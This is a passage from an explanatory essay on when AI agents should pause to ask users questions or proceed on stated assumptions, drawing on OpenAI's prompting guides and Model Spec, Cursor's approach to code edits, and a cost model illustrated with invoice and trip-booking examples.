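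The sample prompt was optional, and the same guide recommends treating risky tools differently. An agent should ask at a much lower level of uncertainty before using a tool that makes payments or deletes files than before using a search tool, because a wrong assumption does more harm and is harder to repair.

The guide also describes how the makers of Cursor, a code editor, handled questions that slowed down long tasks. They instructed GPT-5 to make changes without asking, because Cursor shows every change as a proposal that the user can reject. This suits code edits, where mistakes are easy to fix and the user sees the work before accepting it.

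OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide for its current models, makes the same distinction in its sample prompts. The agent should "make reasonable, reversible assumptions to carry work forward and state them". It should stop to ask if the scope of the task changes significantly, if it can't continue, if only the user can make a decision, or before an irreversible or destructive action. Developers can also provide a tool that lets the agent send a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply.

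That last option lowers the cost of a question because the agent no longer sits idle. If it reduced that cost in the model from 20 to 5, asking would be better than stating an assumption whenever the chance of a mistake exceeded about 0.8%, rather than 3.6%.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, says that a model unsure what the user wants should give a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. An agent should be more cautious and try to minimise irreversible harm from a misunderstanding, but it should also assume that users have ordinary preferences and avoid trivial questions.

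Two examples in the document show how an agent can make wrong assumptions easier to correct. In one, a user asks for a business trip to London. The agent lists its plan, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, neither of which the user mentioned. This list is effectively a ledger that the user sees before the agent books anything, and the user can confirm or correct all of it in one reply. In the other, a user wants old promotional emails deleted. The agent offers to archive them instead, which makes a mistake easy to undo.

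OpenAI has since revised the document several times. The version of 29 October 2026 is built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on using earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the 2025 rules are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's general approach.

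### Fewer interruptions or more questions?

The argument for fewer interruptions is that most defaults are presumably right, many mistakes are easy to undo, and constant questions defeat the purpose of having an agent. Each question can also make the next one less effective. OpenAI warns that users who are repeatedly asked to confirm trivial actions could start approving everything automatically. They would still spend time on every request but would no longer catch mistakes.

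The case for asking more questions is that stating a default works only if someone reads the entry and recognises the mistake. A question at least gets the person to think about the missing detail before the agent acts. Agents are also overconfident, so they will probably ask too few questions if a rule lets them decide when to ask.

A wrong default may also harm only a minority, such as the one investor in twenty who lives abroad, whose losses are hard to see in an average. With the numbers in the model, a 5% chance that the default is wrong is enough to justify a question. It would not be enough if the penalty for asking were 50 instead of 20, even though the investors abroad would lose just as much.

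Some questions are worth asking because the agent can reuse the answer. If the manager confirms once that a supplier bills in euros, and the agent remembers this for the next 40 invoices, a question that costs 20 costs only 0.50 per invoice, which is less than writing and reading an entry each time. The supplier could change its currency, so the agent should store the date of the answer and ask again if a new invoice looks different.

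An agent can also state a default first and ask later if nobody responds. In the invoice example, it could schedule the payment for 3 April and send the manager the ledger on 20 February. If the manager hasn't confirmed the date by 2 March, the agent would ask, because the payment is due on 4 March if the supplier is American. It could wait to ask about the amount until shortly before the payment goes out.
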